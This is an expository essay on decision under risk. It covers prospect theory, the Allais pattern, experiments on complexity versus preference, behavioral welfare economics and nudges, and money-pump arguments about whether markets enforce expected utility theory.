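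Many theorists had responded to Allais by dropping cancellation, and a few had dropped transitivity. They hoped to end up with a theory that was still reasonable but fitted behavior better. Tversky and Kahneman replied that people also violate the two strongest rules. They asked 150 students to make two decisions at the same time, with these results:

| Decision | Option | Chose it |
|---|---|---|
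| First | A: a sure gain of 240 dollars | 84% |
| First | B: a 25% chance of gaining 1,000 dollars | 16% |
| Second | C: a sure loss of 750 dollars | 13% |
| Second | D: a 75% chance of losing 1,000 dollars | 87% |

Altogether, 73% of the students chose A and D, and only 3% chose B and C. But A and D together give a 25% chance of winning 240 dollars and a 75% chance of losing 760, while B and C give a 25% chance of winning 250 and a 75% chance of losing 750. When the researchers presented the options in this combined form, everyone chose the better one.

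No single theory can both describe these students and serve as a standard, because an accurate description must allow the choice of A and D and a useful standard must forbid it. This is a strong argument for separating the two roles, but not for choosing expected utility theory as the standard, since several rival theories also forbid dominated choices. Expected utility theory differs from most of them by requiring independence, which belongs to the rule that Tversky and Kahneman ranked lowest. Calling the Allais pattern an anomaly therefore requires a separate argument for independence.

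They had some evidence that bears on that argument. They asked physicians to choose between treatments for a tumor in three cases. In each case, a patient who doesn't survive the treatment dies within a month.

| Case | Riskier treatment | Safer treatment | Chose the riskier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% chance of living 30 years | 18 years for certain | 35% |
| 2 | 20% chance of living 30 years | 25% chance of living 18 years | 68% |
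| 3 | 25% chance that the tumor is treatable; if it is, the same as in case 1 | 25% chance that the tumor is treatable; if it is, the same as in case 1 | 32% |

Cases 2 and 3 offer the same overall chances, because 25% of 80% is 20%. Under independence, someone who prefers the safer treatment in case 1 should also prefer it in the other two cases. Most physicians preferred it in case 3 but not in case 2. In case 3, they could easily see that the treatments were equivalent if the tumor was untreatable.

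Tversky and Kahneman concluded that people obey the axioms when it is obvious how they apply and often violate them otherwise. This makes it harder to defend the Allais pattern by saying that people reject independence, since the same physicians followed that axiom in case 3. A defender could say that the physicians instead reject the reduction principle, and care whether a risk comes in one stage or two. But it is hard to see why a patient would want their doctor to care about that.

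### Reference points, losses and weights

In prospect theory, a person first frames the options, for example by deciding what counts as a gain, and then evaluates them. The value of an outcome depends on how far it is above or below a reference point, which is usually what the person already has. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, used this formula for a gain or loss of *x* dollars:

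v(x) = x^0.88 if x ≥ 0

v(x) = −2.25(−x)^0.88 if x < 0

The exponent is below 1, so each extra dollar won or lost matters a little less than the one before. The 2.25 represents loss aversion, making a loss count more than twice as much as a gain of the same size. Both numbers are medians from an experiment in which 25 graduate students made many choices between gambles and sure amounts.

People also replace probabilities with decision weights. The weighting formula is the one that earlier turned a 90% chance of full health into a weight of 0.71, with γ = 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. It gives small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little. The students' median valuations of some simple gambles show the effect:

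| Gamble | 5% chance | 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Winning 100 dollars | 14 | 78 |
| Losing 100 dollars | −8 | −84 |

The average payoffs would be 5, 95, −5 and −95 dollars. The students overpaid for an unlikely prize, undervalued a likely one, and would have paid extra to avoid an unlikely loss. Faced with a likely loss, they would rather gamble than pay 90 dollars to avoid it. Of the 25 students, 22 showed all four tendencies. Overweighting small probabilities helps explain why people buy both insurance and lottery tickets, without the curve that Friedman and Savage needed to explain it.

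### The Allais pattern with decision weights

In the 1992 version of the theory, weights depend on how an outcome ranks within its gamble. The weight of a prize is the weight of the chance of winning at least that much, minus the weight of the chance of winning more. Allais's gambles require three weights:

- w(0.10) = 0.1863
- w(0.11) = 0.1952
- w(0.99) = 0.9116

Gamble 2 offers a 10% chance of 2,500,000 dollars and a 99% chance of at least 500,000. The larger prize therefore gets a weight of 0.1863, and the smaller one gets 0.9116 − 0.1863 = 0.7253. If the smaller prize has a value of 1 and the larger one a value of *r*, as before, the gambles are worth

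- Gamble 1: 1
- Gamble 2: 0.7253 + 0.1863r
- Gamble 3: 0.1952
- Gamble 4: 0.1863r

A person prefers Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 if *r* is below about 1.47, and Gamble 4 to Gamble 3 if *r* is above about 1.05. Anyone whose *r* lies between these limits shows the Allais pattern. In expected utility theory both limits are 1.1, so no value of *r* produces the pattern. The weights separate the limits because raising the chance of winning from 99% to 100% counts about ten times as much as raising it from 10% to 11%.

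However, with the median exponent of 0.88, the larger prize is worth 5^0.88, or about 4.1 times as much as the smaller one. Someone with this value function would choose Gambles 2 and 4, which expected utility theory also allows. The Allais pattern requires an exponent below about 0.24. Tversky and Kahneman estimated their exponent from sums of up to 400 dollars, and values may well level off much faster for much larger sums. Prospect theory therefore allows the Allais pattern, but predicts it only with a further assumption about how people value large sums.

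### How well does expected utility theory predict?

At a workshop for money managers, Tversky and Kahneman tested independence with bets on the next day's change in the Dow Jones index. One option paid 25,000 dollars whatever happened. The other paid 75,000 if the index rose by more than 35 points, nothing if it rose by 30 to 35, and 25,000 otherwise. Of the 156 managers, 68% took the sure sum. In a second problem, both options paid nothing instead of 25,000 if the index rose by less than 30 points, and 77% took the riskier one. 53% made both choices, which is the Allais pattern. Both options depended on the same index, so theories of regret that compare results state by state can't explain these choices.

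The pattern is famous, but Pavlo Blavatskyy, Andreas Ortmann and Valentyn Panchenko reviewed the experiments in 2022 and called it fragile. It is more likely to appear when the prizes are large and hypothetical and when the middle prize is close to the top one, and in some designs it reverses. In Humphrey and Kruse's experiment, described earlier, people's first choices violated the sure-thing principle about equally often in each direction. Someone who believes that people maximize expected utility but make random mistakes could accept that result much more easily than the one from the money managers.

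Researchers usually pick such problems because they expect violations. In 2021 Joshua Peterson and colleagues avoided this selection by collecting choices on roughly ten thousand computer-generated problems. A flexible version of prospect theory predicted the choices better than a flexible version of expected utility theory. Models in which an option's value can depend on the other option predicted them better than either.

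Departures from expected utility theory persist even when the rewards are large. Tversky and Kahneman describe an experiment in Beijing in which students could earn about three times their normal monthly income in one session. The students still priced a 5% chance of a prize at about three times its average payoff, though this may be partly because they were asked for selling prices, which people tend to set high.

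Expected utility theory also has trouble explaining ordinary caution about small bets, as Matthew Rabin showed in 2000. Suppose a woman turns down an even chance of losing 100 dollars or gaining 110, and would do so however rich she was. If her utility depends on her total wealth, gaining 110 dollars can't add more utility than losing 100 would take away, so a dollar she might gain is worth on average at most 10/11 of a dollar she might lose. If her utility curve also gets flatter as she gets richer, an extra dollar loses at least 1/11 of its value with every 210 dollars she adds to her wealth. By the time she is 21,000 dollars richer, an extra dollar is worth less than a ten-thousandth of what it is worth to her now. The utility of even an infinite gain is therefore limited, and Rabin calculated that she would have to refuse an even chance of losing 1,000 dollars or winning any sum, however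 large.

Hardly anyone is that cautious. Prospect theory avoids the problem because it measures the outcomes of each gamble anew from the reference point. With the formula above, losing 100 dollars has a value of −129 and gaining 110 has a value of 63, so the woman refuses the small bet. But losing 1,000 dollars has a value of −982 and gaining 3,000 has a value of 1,148, so she would accept a bet with an even chance of each. The decision weights don't change either choice.

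Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms do not require outcomes to be levels of total wealth. An economist could avoid Rabin's result by applying the expected utility formula to gains and losses. But a person may then value the same final wealth differently depending on where they started, which is psychologically plausible but harder to defend as a standard for someone planning their finances.

### Did norms shape the descriptive theories?

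The 1979 theory weights each probability separately, so it can predict that people will choose a dominated option, as in the earlier example of two lottery tickets. Mark Machina wrote that this made prospect theory "unacceptable as a descriptive model of behavior toward risk". In their 1986 paper, Tversky and Kahneman replied that the objection failed because people had been observed choosing dominated options.

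In 1992, Tversky and Kahneman revised prospect theory to use rank-dependent weights, which build on a proposal by John Quiggin. With these weights, the theory never predicts that someone will choose a dominated option. They described dominance as "an assumption that many theorists are reluctant to give up". They also made the change because the new weights work for gambles with many outcomes and for events with unknown probabilities. But Tversky and Kahneman admitted that the revised theory could no longer explain why people choose dominated options when the dominance is hard to see.

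This supports Starmer's charge that economists restricted their descriptive theories for normative reasons. He adds that most economic models of risky choice kept assuming transitivity even though Tversky had found people choosing in cycles in 1969. Economists also made little effort to explain why wording changes people's choices. They worked mostly on violations of independence, which some of them considered reasonable.

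Starmer's partial defense of such commitments draws on the philosophers Thomas Kuhn and Imre Lakatos. In Lakatos's terms, transitivity and dominance could belong to the "hard core" of research on risky choice, which researchers protect while they revise everything else. This is a fair defense of working on one problem at a time, since researchers who tried to explain every effect of wording at once might not produce any usable formula.

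But Lakatos also thought that a research program should predict new facts. By that standard, the intransitive choices that Starmer found in his experiment support the 1979 theory, because they confirmed a new prediction.

### Is prospect theory another as-if model?

In 2010 Nathan Berg and Gerd Gigerenzer accused behavioral economists of doing what they themselves had criticized in Friedman. Prospect theory still multiplies the value of each outcome by a weight and adds up the results. It has more adjustable numbers than expected utility theory, which helps it fit the data, but nobody had shown that people perform this longer calculation. Berg and Gigerenzer wanted economists to study the simple rules people use, such as comparing the worst outcomes first. They also objected that behavioral economists had kept the old norm without checking whether people who violate it end up worse off.

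Tversky and Kahneman had already conceded part of the first point in 1992, when they wrote that people simplify complex problems with various shortcuts, which depend on how the problem is presented and are hard to put into a formula. Their account of framing is a claim about mental processes and has direct support, for instance from the students who evaluated two decisions separately. The formula for weights and values summarizes choices and, like any as-if model, may fail in a new setting. The second objection is about the norm, so better descriptions of behavior can't answer it.

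### Preferences or responses to complexity?

If the weights only summarize choices, something else must explain those choices. People may care more about certainty and losses than expected utility theory allows, or they may find gambles hard to evaluate and make systematic mistakes. Oprea (2024), in *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity*, tried to separate these explanations by removing the risk from the choices while keeping them hard to evaluate.

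Participants saw a description of 100 boxes, for example 90 containing 25 dollars and 10 containing nothing. In the lottery version, they would receive the contents of one box picked at random. In the "mirror" version, they would receive the average of all the boxes, which is 22.50 dollars for certain. Attitudes to risk can't affect the value of a mirror, and pricing it at anything other than the average is an error.

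The 184 participants in the main experiment made much the same errors with mirrors as with lotteries. They overvalued mirrors with a few full boxes and undervalued those with many, and the pattern reversed for losses. By Oprea's measure, the distortions that economists attribute to probability weighting were 97% as strong in mirrors as in lotteries, and loss aversion was 80% as strong. People whose valuations were further from the average payoff in one version also tended to be further from it in the other, with a correlation of 0.68. Making the arithmetic easier had little effect. Among university students with better training and five times the stakes, the figures for mirrors fell to 82% and 54%.

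Oprea concludes that much of the behavior behind prospect theory is mistakes caused by complexity and tells us little about what people want. In 2025 the research blog Data Colada replied that the experiment had confused its participants. Three quarters of them made at least one error on the comprehension questions. The rest typically priced mirrors correctly, at the average, but still priced lotteries as prospect theory predicts. The post summarizes *Decisions under risk are decisions under complexity comment*, a formal reply that the post's author wrote with Daniel Banki, Robert Walatka and George Wu.

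Confusion can look like probability weighting. A mirror with ten full boxes is worth $2.50, and most of the amounts on the list participants chose from were higher than that. Someone clicking at random will overvalue it on average, and will undervalue a mirror with 90 full boxes for the same reason. The critics found that 21% of Oprea's participants gave a better option a lower price than a worse one at least once, compared with about 3% in earlier studies. An experiment this noisy is a poor guide to the amount of confusion in those studies. Oprea agrees that such noise can produce the same patterns and that experimenters have paid too little attention to it.

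Choices between two options avoid the problem with the list, but the results so far conflict. Oprea cites a 2023 experiment by Ferdinand Vieider in which people chose between mirrors almost exactly as they chose between lotteries. In a newer experiment, Wu found that people took more risks for unlikely gains than for likely ones when choosing between lotteries, but not when choosing between mirrors.

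The critics' best evidence comes from the participants who made no comprehension errors, and it suggests that complexity isn't the full explanation. They were presumably better than average at working things out, so it isn't surprising that they priced mirrors correctly. A lottery has no correct price that they could have calculated in the same way, so their lottery prices could reflect a real attitude to risk, or a shortcut they used when calculation couldn't give them a price.

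### What the answer would mean for the norm

If the departures are mistakes, they aren't evidence for or against expected utility theory as a standard. People who overvalue a 10% chance because gambles are confusing might still want to give extra weight to certainty once they understood everything.

If the departures from expected utility theory are preferences, its defenders have to show that something is wrong with having them, which returns to the dispute between Allais and Savage. Prospect theory still wouldn't become the new norm, because few people would recommend having preferences that change with the wording of the options.

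There may also be cases in between. *Simplicity and Risk* (Puri, 2025) treats the response to complexity as a preference in its own right. In Puri's experiments, people demanded more compensation for risk when the gamble was more complicated. Paying a little to avoid a complicated gamble can be sensible if studying it would take an hour, but it is harder to justify for someone who already knows the odds and can see that a simpler gamble offers the same ones.

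Oprea's lotteries each had only two possible outcomes, so his results don't directly show what causes the Allais pattern, but the mirror method could help explain it. The mirror of Gamble 1 pays 500,000 dollars and the mirror of Gamble 2 pays 695,000. If many people still chose the first, the usual preference for Gamble 1 would be hard to explain entirely as a considered taste for certainty. If almost nobody did, Allais's explanation would be more plausible, though Savage could still ask whether a taste for certainty is a good reason to violate independence.

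## Calling choices mistakes in public policy

Economists have traditionally judged policies by how well they satisfy people's preferences, which they infer from choices. This becomes difficult when choices depend on details that seem irrelevant. In 1990 Kahneman and two colleagues asked some students how much money they would take instead of a coffee mug. They gave other students a mug first and asked how much they would sell it for. The median answer was $3.12 in the first group and $7.12 in the second, although everyone was choosing between leaving with a mug and leaving with money. An economist can't tell from these answers which figure measures what a mug is worth to people.

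Behavioral welfare economics tries to evaluate policies despite such inconsistencies. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) describes its usual method. The economist assumes that people have consistent "latent" preferences that errors prevent them from acting on. The economist tries to recover the latent preferences by removing the effects of the errors from the observed choices, and then recommends policies that satisfy those preferences.

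The best-known policies of this kind are nudges, which influence choices by changing how options are presented, without taking any away. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularized the idea in their 2008 book *Nudge*, discuss a cafeteria where customers tend to take whatever food is most prominent. The director has to put something in front, and can't just give customers what they want, because what they choose depends on the display. Thaler and Sunstein think the director should arrange the food to make the customers better off, "as judged by themselves".

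Cafeteria customers who take cake when cake is in front and fruit when fruit is in front seem to judge cake better in one case and fruit better in the other. To resolve this, Thaler and Sunstein ask what the customers would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. Infante and colleagues point out that this helps the cafeteria's director decide how to display the food only if that choice wouldn't also depend on the display.

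When energy companies sell the same electricity under complicated tariffs, many households fail to pick the cheapest. Hardly anyone wants to pay more for the same electricity, so it is reasonable to call this a mistake. It is harder to say what mistake someone makes by violating an axiom of expected utility theory.

### From a finding to a verdict

Bleichrodt and colleagues' method for correcting health utilities can be applied to Allais's gambles. Suppose a man chooses Gambles 1 and 4. He also says that a 94% chance of 2,500,000 dollars would be exactly as good to him as 500,000 dollars for certain. The analysis has three steps:

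1. Describe his choices with prospect theory. Using the same weighting formula as before, a 94% chance gets a weight of about 0.77. The larger prize is therefore worth 1/0.77, or about 1.29 times as much to him as the smaller one. With this value, prospect theory correctly predicts that he will choose Gambles 1 and 4.
2. Keep the 1.29 but replace the weights with the stated probabilities. Gamble 1 is now worth 1 and Gamble 2 is worth 0.89 + 0.10 × 1.29, or about 1.02. Gamble 3 is worth 0.11 and Gamble 4 about 0.13.
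3. Conclude that his latent preferences are for Gambles 2 and 4. Choosing Gamble 1 was a mistake, and someone acting on his behalf should take Gamble 2.

The first step describes his behavior. The second uses expected utility theory to criticize it, since uneven weights are errors only if a rational person would weigh outcomes by their probabilities. An analyst who thought it rational to give certainty extra weight could stop after the first step and find no mistake.

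Which choice the analyst calls a mistake also depends on the descriptive theory. If the analyst had assumed that the man followed expected utility theory when he gave the 94% answer, the analyst would have inferred that the larger prize was worth 1/0.94, or about 1.06, times as much to him as the smaller one. His latent preferences would then be for Gambles 1 and 3, and his mistake would be choosing Gamble 4.

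Infante and colleagues ask where the error is in choices like these. The man would have made one if he had tried to calculate expected utilities and mistaken the weights for the probabilities. But he knew the probabilities, and if someone had asked him the chance of getting nothing from Gamble 2, he would surely have said 1%. He only chose as if he had false beliefs. An as-if claim may be enough to predict his choices, but we need evidence about how he reasoned to call them errors of reasoning.

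### Which choice should change?

Even if expected utility theory is the right standard, it may not identify the mistaken choice. *The precision fallacy* (Thoma, 2026) gives an example about renting a home, relabeled here.

| Apartment | Size | Commute | Distance from nature |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | medium | short | far |
| y | small | medium | close |
| z | large | long | medium |

A woman compares the apartments in pairs and takes whichever is better in more respects. She chooses x over y for its size and commute, y over z for its commute and closeness to nature, and z over x for its size and closeness to nature. Her choices form a cycle like the one described earlier. Reversing any one of them would make her consistent, but each reversal gives a different ranking:

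- If she changes her first choice, the order is y, z, x.
- If she changes her second, it is z, x, y.
- If she changes her third, it is x, y, z.

Dietrich and colleagues point out that to know which ranking to use, a policymaker would have to find a fault in how the chooser formed one particular preference. Here she formed all three preferences in the same way. If her method was faulty, the policymaker should discard all three, which leaves no ranking.

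Thoma argues that there may be no correct ranking to find. The woman cares about size, commuting and nature, but may never have settled how much of one she would give up for another. Expected utility theory requires her to settle this but does not specify how. The same can be true of someone who chooses Gambles 1 and 4, who could become consistent by being either more or less cautious. Thoma calls it a fallacy to conclude that, because people ought to have precise preferences, we can already measure their welfare precisely.

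When people's own judgments don't settle what they really prefer, an economist who measures it anyway has to add an assumption. Thoma notes that advocates of nudging tend to assume that people really prefer the healthier option, and thinks that corrections based on prospect theory favor a neutral attitude to risk. There may be good reasons for both, but a policy that relies on either no longer rests only on people's own judgments.

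Policymakers also risk intervening where nobody is worse off. If the woman switches between apartments before signing a lease and it costs her nothing, her inconsistency does no harm. An agent who charges her a fee for each switch would make it harmful, but a policymaker could limit the fees without deciding which apartment she should take.

### Is there a consistent chooser underneath?

Infante and colleagues object more generally that economists who look for latent preferences treat each person as an "inner rational agent" inside a psychological shell that distorts its decisions. Nothing in psychology shows that such an agent exists. Behavioral economics began partly because researchers recognized that people's mental processes don't necessarily produce consistent choices. Kahneman pointed out in 1996 that consistent choices therefore need a psychological explanation as much as inconsistent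 ones do.

Psychologists distinguish fast, automatic thinking (System 1) from slow, deliberate thinking (System 2). There is no obvious reason to expect that System 2 could produce a complete set of consistent preferences on its own, as the inner agent would have to. It evolved later than System 1 and seems to help mainly when System 1 runs into difficulty.

Infante and colleagues illustrate the problem with Joe, who takes cake or fruit depending on which is at the front of the cafeteria counter. They imagine a "SuperReasoner" with Joe's tastes and feelings but perfect self-control, enormous intelligence and all published information. The SuperReasoner knows exactly how much healthier the fruit is and how much more he would enjoy the cake. But these facts may not determine which is better for him overall. If they don't, he can take whichever is in front without breaking any rule of reasoning.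 He could instead adopt a fixed ranking for the sake of consistency, but he would have made it up, and it would make little sense to say that Joe had it all along.

In a 2012 book, Hausman defended the search for undistorted preferences. He holds that a preference is a total comparative evaluation. On this view, the cake's position isn't a reason to value it more, so someone who reasons well can't conclude that cake is better than fruit only when the cake is in front. Infante and colleagues answer that good reasoning may not show whether cake or fruit is better, and that Hausman doesn't claim it always produces a ranking.

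Another reply is that latent preferences don't require an inner agent. Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, argues that structural rationality, which concerns how people's attitudes fit together, can make sense of these preferences. He distinguishes it from procedural rationality, which concerns how people reason. Thoma also suggests thinking of latent preferences as those a person would have if they were rational, given what they care about. This avoids the implausible psychology, but the woman looking for an apartment still has three possible rankings. Beck appeals to further reasons for choosing among them. The policymaker would then have to defend those reasons and couldn't simply say that the choice was the woman's own.

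### Savage's error and the policymaker's

Savage said that he had corrected an error when he switched from Gamble 4 to Gamble 3. Dietrich and colleagues argue that this doesn't support economists who want to correct other people's choices, because Savage meant something different by "error".

Policies apply to many people at once, so they must correct only errors that almost everyone would recognize, such as overlooking an option or misreading a price. Savage's first choices, Gambles 1 and 4, contained no such error, so correcting for these errors would not have changed them. He changed his mind because he approved of the preference he formed from the ticket table. That is coherent, but his approval doesn't give anyone else a reason to change their choices.

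Dietrich and colleagues consider whether an economist could take each person through Savage's reasoning in an interview. This would have the advantage of relying on the person's own standards, but it would produce consistent preferences only if the person approved of a description that leads to them. Many people might not approve of one, since Savage's argument didn't persuade almost half of the violators in Humphrey and Kruse's experiment.

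Savage can still recommend his principle to others, who can consider his argument and reject it. But a nudge toward Gamble 3 could change people's choices without convincing them of anything.

### Discarding only impaired choices

Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed an alternative in 2007 and 2009 that doesn't assume latent preferences. The economist looks at what a person chooses under different conditions. If the person always chooses one option over another, the economist concludes that the chosen option is better for them. If the choice depends on the conditions, the economist draws no conclusion about that pair, unless there is evidence that the person's thinking or self-control was impaired under some of them. In that case the economist discards the impaired choices and looks at the rest.

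Suppose a woman would take as little as 4 dollars instead of a mug, but wouldn't sell a mug she already had for less than 7. An economist can say that she is better off with the mug than with 2 dollars, and better off with 9 dollars than with the mug. But the economist can't say whether she is better off with the mug or with 5 dollars, unless one of the two situations impaired her judgment.

Under this method, violating an axiom doesn't count as an impairment. If a man always takes Gamble 1 over Gamble 2 and Gamble 4 over Gamble 3, and he understands them, the economist accepts both choices. But if he prefers Gamble 3 when he sees the ticket table, the economist has no ranking of Gambles 3 and 4. Thoma thinks this method represents unsettled preferences more faithfully. It supports fewer interventions, but economists can still use it to make recommendations where people's interests are clear,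 as she thinks they are in some decisions about pension plan defaults.

The method depends on identifying impaired choices. In *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026) call a choice "improvable" if a planner with the person's information and objectives, but a perfect ability to find the best option, would choose differently. They avoid the word "mistake" because a quick rule of thumb may be sensible for someone with limited time, even if a person better at calculating could improve on the result.

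People can make a bad decision in three ways, by misunderstanding their options, failing to find the best one, or having the wrong objectives. Bernheim and colleagues doubt that anyone could prove with evidence that a person's objectives are wrong. People who drink too much soda because they don't know the health risks have misunderstood their options. But if they know all the consequences and still think the pleasure is worth it, no further facts can show that they are wrong.

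Someone who shows the Allais pattern may understand the gambles and want to give certainty extra weight. That objective conflicts with the independence axiom. A critic can argue against it, but the violation isn't evidence that the person failed to get what they wanted. Bernheim and colleagues treat axiom violations, choices of dominated options and reversals of earlier choices as possible signs of a problem.

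### Testing the tests

Bernheim and colleagues compared three other ways of detecting improvable choices. In their main experiment, 999 participants made choices such as one between $26 for certain and a 90% chance of $30. In other choices, both probabilities were one fifth as large, such as a 20% chance of $26 or an 18% chance of $30. Under independence, this change should not affect which option people choose. Participants instead showed the common ratio effect, choosing the safer option less often when neither option was certain, as the physicians did in Tversky and Kahneman's tumor problem.

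The first test checked whether people could fill in a table with the chances and prizes of each option. The second asked people to rate their confidence in their choice from 0 to 100. The third used riskless versions of the choices, in which people compared sums such as $26 and 0.9 × $30, much like Oprea's mirrors. If people showed the same pattern in these choices, where it was plainly wrong, the pattern in the risky choices might also be an error.

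| Choices | Took the certain sum | Common ratio effect |
|---|---|---|
| Table correct | 75% | 15 points |
| Table incorrect | 67% | 8 points |
| Confidence of 50 or more | 78% | 19 points |
| Confidence below 50 | 43% | −15 points |
| Riskless version | 64% | 14 points |

The second column covers choices in which one option was a guaranteed sum. In the riskless version, it shows how often people took the sum they didn't have to calculate. Correct answers in that version would have produced a rate of 50% and no common ratio effect.

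The tests give conflicting results on whether the common ratio effect is a mistake. The effect was larger among people who understood the options, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain it. Confidence suggests that the choices without the effect are the suspicious ones, while comparison with the riskless version suggests that the effect itself is an error.

Follow-up experiments gave reasons to distrust the last two tests. When 600 new participants explained why they weren't fully confident in their risky choices, only 22% of the explanations included a main reason that implied they could have chosen better. In half of the explanations, a main reason was simply that their chosen option was risky. The riskless choices had the problem Oprea's critics had raised. In one version of the main experiment, the common ratio effect was 23 points when people mistook the riskless options for gambles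 and only 4 points when they didn't.

The table test is more reliable, but in the riskless choices, where there was a right answer, it missed about a quarter of the errors. Some of the risky choices that passed the test could therefore probably have been improved too.

The table test still has an advantage over looking for axiom violations, because it applies to one choice at a time. If a woman mistakes a 90% chance for a 50% chance when making a choice, an economist has a reason to discard that choice, even if it is consistent with all her others. An axiom violation doesn't show which choice to discard. Bernheim and colleagues also think discarding a good choice is worse than keeping a bad one, since it may lead to a policy that overrules what someone wanted. By that standard, a violation of independence is weak grounds for intervening when the person understands the options.

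## Whether markets and exploitation make behavior fit the norm

If bad choices cost people money, policymakers may not need to correct them, because people might learn from their losses or lose so much that they no longer affect the market. This argument is the most promising way to supply the linking premise that Friedman and Savage lacked, because it doesn't depend on anyone finding the axioms appealing.

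Friedman made an argument of this kind about firms in his 1953 essay. A firm may make decisions by habit or even chance. If those decisions come close to maximizing its expected returns, the firm prospers and can expand. Otherwise it loses resources and can survive only with money from outside. Friedman called this "natural selection" and thought it a good reason to accept that firms behave as if they maximize returns. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950), Armen Alchian had already proposed replacing the assumption that firms maximize profits with selection among the actions they try.

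Starmer considers whether the argument could extend to expected utility theory. The extension isn't automatic, since a firm that keeps losing money goes bankrupt, while a person who violates the independence axiom may lose nothing. For it to work, three things have to be true:

- Violating the axioms costs money.
- Someone exploits the violations.
- The losses change people's behavior or drive them out of the market.

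### Do violations cost money?

Suppose a woman with the Allais pattern holds Gamble 3, which pays 500,000 dollars on tickets 1–11 of Savage's hundred. She prefers Gamble 4, so she pays a trader 1 dollar to swap. The trader then tells her whether the winning ticket is one of the first eleven. If it isn't, both gambles pay nothing and she has lost a dollar. If it is, Gamble 3 would now give her 500,000 dollars for certain, while Gamble 4 might give her nothing. If she likes certainty enough to pay another dollar to swap back, she has Gamble 3 again but is 2 dollars poorer. Whichever ticket wins, she would have done better to refuse the first swap.

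But she can avoid this without giving up the Allais pattern. If she sees that she would swap back, she can refuse the first offer, or she can take Gamble 4 and resolve to keep it whatever the trader tells her. In Allais's original problems, where nobody offers a second swap, she can go on choosing Gambles 1 and 4 at no cost.

*A centipede for intransitive preferrers* (Rabinowicz, 2001) explains that foresight also protects someone with circular preferences from the standard money pump, but that more elaborate series of trades can exploit even someone who looks ahead. *Money-Pump Arguments*, a book-length defense of such arguments, relies on these more elaborate versions and argues that sticking to a plan creates its own problems.

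Anyone could avoid money pumps by refusing every trade, but they would miss good offers. Cubitt and Sugden (2001), in *On money pumps*, define invulnerability to money pumps and therefore add a second requirement, which they call "maximal opportunism". They show that behavior can meet both requirements while satisfying none of the standard consistency assumptions. They can derive a consistent ranking and the sure-thing principle only by adding two further conditions, so anyone predicting that people obey the axioms would need evidence for those conditions too.

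Even if a philosopher can design a series of trades that would exploit anyone who violates expected utility theory, those trades can affect behavior only if people actually encounter them.

### Does anyone exploit them?

We rarely see people exploiting inconsistencies in each other's preferences to extract money. Starmer mentions the tempting conclusion that most people's preferences must be roughly consistent, since otherwise someone would be taking advantage of them.

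Competition is another explanation for the absence of money pumps. If one trader charges the woman a dollar for each swap, a rival can offer to do it for fifty cents, and so on until almost no profit is left. Laibson and Yariv (2007), in *Safety in Markets*, prove a similar result for an economy in which consumers can have unusual preferences about spending over time and mistaken beliefs about their own future behavior. In a competitive equilibrium, no consumer makes a series of trades that leaves them with strictly less than they started with, although a monopolist could have exploited some of them. The absence of money pumps is therefore no evidence that people's preferences are standard. An earlier version (Yariv and Laibson, 2004) adds that when trading is costly, such losses are plausible only for people who mispredict what they will do later.

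This is awkward for the selection argument, which relies on competition to punish inconsistency. In this model, competition protects inconsistent people from the punishment.

Economists can still calculate how much an exploiter could take. The shopper in Samuelson's example paid 24 dollars for both of her weekly baskets of apples and bread. A trader who bought each basket at the other week's prices would have paid 21 dollars. If he could sell her both baskets at the prices she paid, he would make 3 dollars, or 12.5% of her spending. To do this, he would have to know her choices in advance, and first-week prices would have to return after he bought her first basket at second-week prices.

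Echenique, Lee and Shum (2011), in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, applied this measure to the food purchases of 494 households at four grocery stores in a Midwestern American city. They grouped two years of checkout records into four-week periods. At some point, 396 of the households made purchases that no single utility function could explain. But the typical violation was small, with a money-pump cost of about 6% of food spending, or $12.80 for a household spending the average $213 a month. Errors in the recorded prices, which left out coupons, could account for violations of this size, although the statistical test tends to miss real violations.

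These figures show that inconsistency would cost most households little even if someone exploited it. Nobody did, and Echenique and colleagues call the exploiter a "fictional character". They also simulated households that divided their spending among products at random, and only three or four of the 494 violated the conditions. So consistent purchases don't necessarily show that people have learned from losses to choose well. The test also used grocery purchases rather than choices between lotteries, so a household could pass it and still violate independence.

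### Do people learn from their losses?

In a 1990 study of preference reversals, Yun-Peng Chu and Ruey-Ling Chu introduced an exploiter, which ordinary markets lack. A preference reversal occurs when someone chooses one bet but puts a higher price on another. For example, many people would choose an 81% chance of £4 over a 19% chance of £18, yet ask more money for the second bet.

Suppose a man values the long shot at 5 pounds and the safer bet at 3.50. A trader can sell him the long shot for 5 pounds, let him exchange it for the safer bet, and buy that back for 3.50. He is now 1.50 poorer and has no bet.

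Chu and Chu forced participants with inconsistent answers through losing cycles like this one. *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept* (Loomes, Starmer and Sugden, 2007) reports that the participants quickly learned to give answers that nobody could exploit, and did the same with new bets. A 2003 experiment by Cherry, Crocker and Shogren found that the lesson carried over to hypothetical choices about things like seeing a grizzly bear. But Cherry and Shogren later produced similar effects by teaching people about money pumps with made-up examples, so people may not need to lose money to learn this.

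Loomes and colleagues doubt that these experiments explain much everyday behavior. The participants lost money within minutes of giving an inconsistent answer, and the reason was obvious. Outside the laboratory, such open exploitation is mostly limited to confidence tricks. People probably avoid those by following simple rules, such as ignoring unsolicited offers at the door. These rules work just as well for someone with inconsistent preferences.

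Evidence from ordinary trading is mixed. People usually demand more to sell something than they would pay to buy it, as the students with coffee mugs did. In a 2003 field experiment at a market for sports cards, the economist John List found that this gap was smallest among the most experienced traders. Experience may have reduced the gap, but people who hate parting with their cards may also be less likely to become experienced traders. Even professional card dealers violated dominance in a 2002 study by List, in a pattern known as "more is less".

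Many laboratory experiments have found that the gap between buying and selling prices shrinks when people repeat an auction. Starmer suggests that people arrive with habits from haggling, such as asking for more than they would accept. When they miss a profitable sale as a result, they start to ask for what the item is worth to them.

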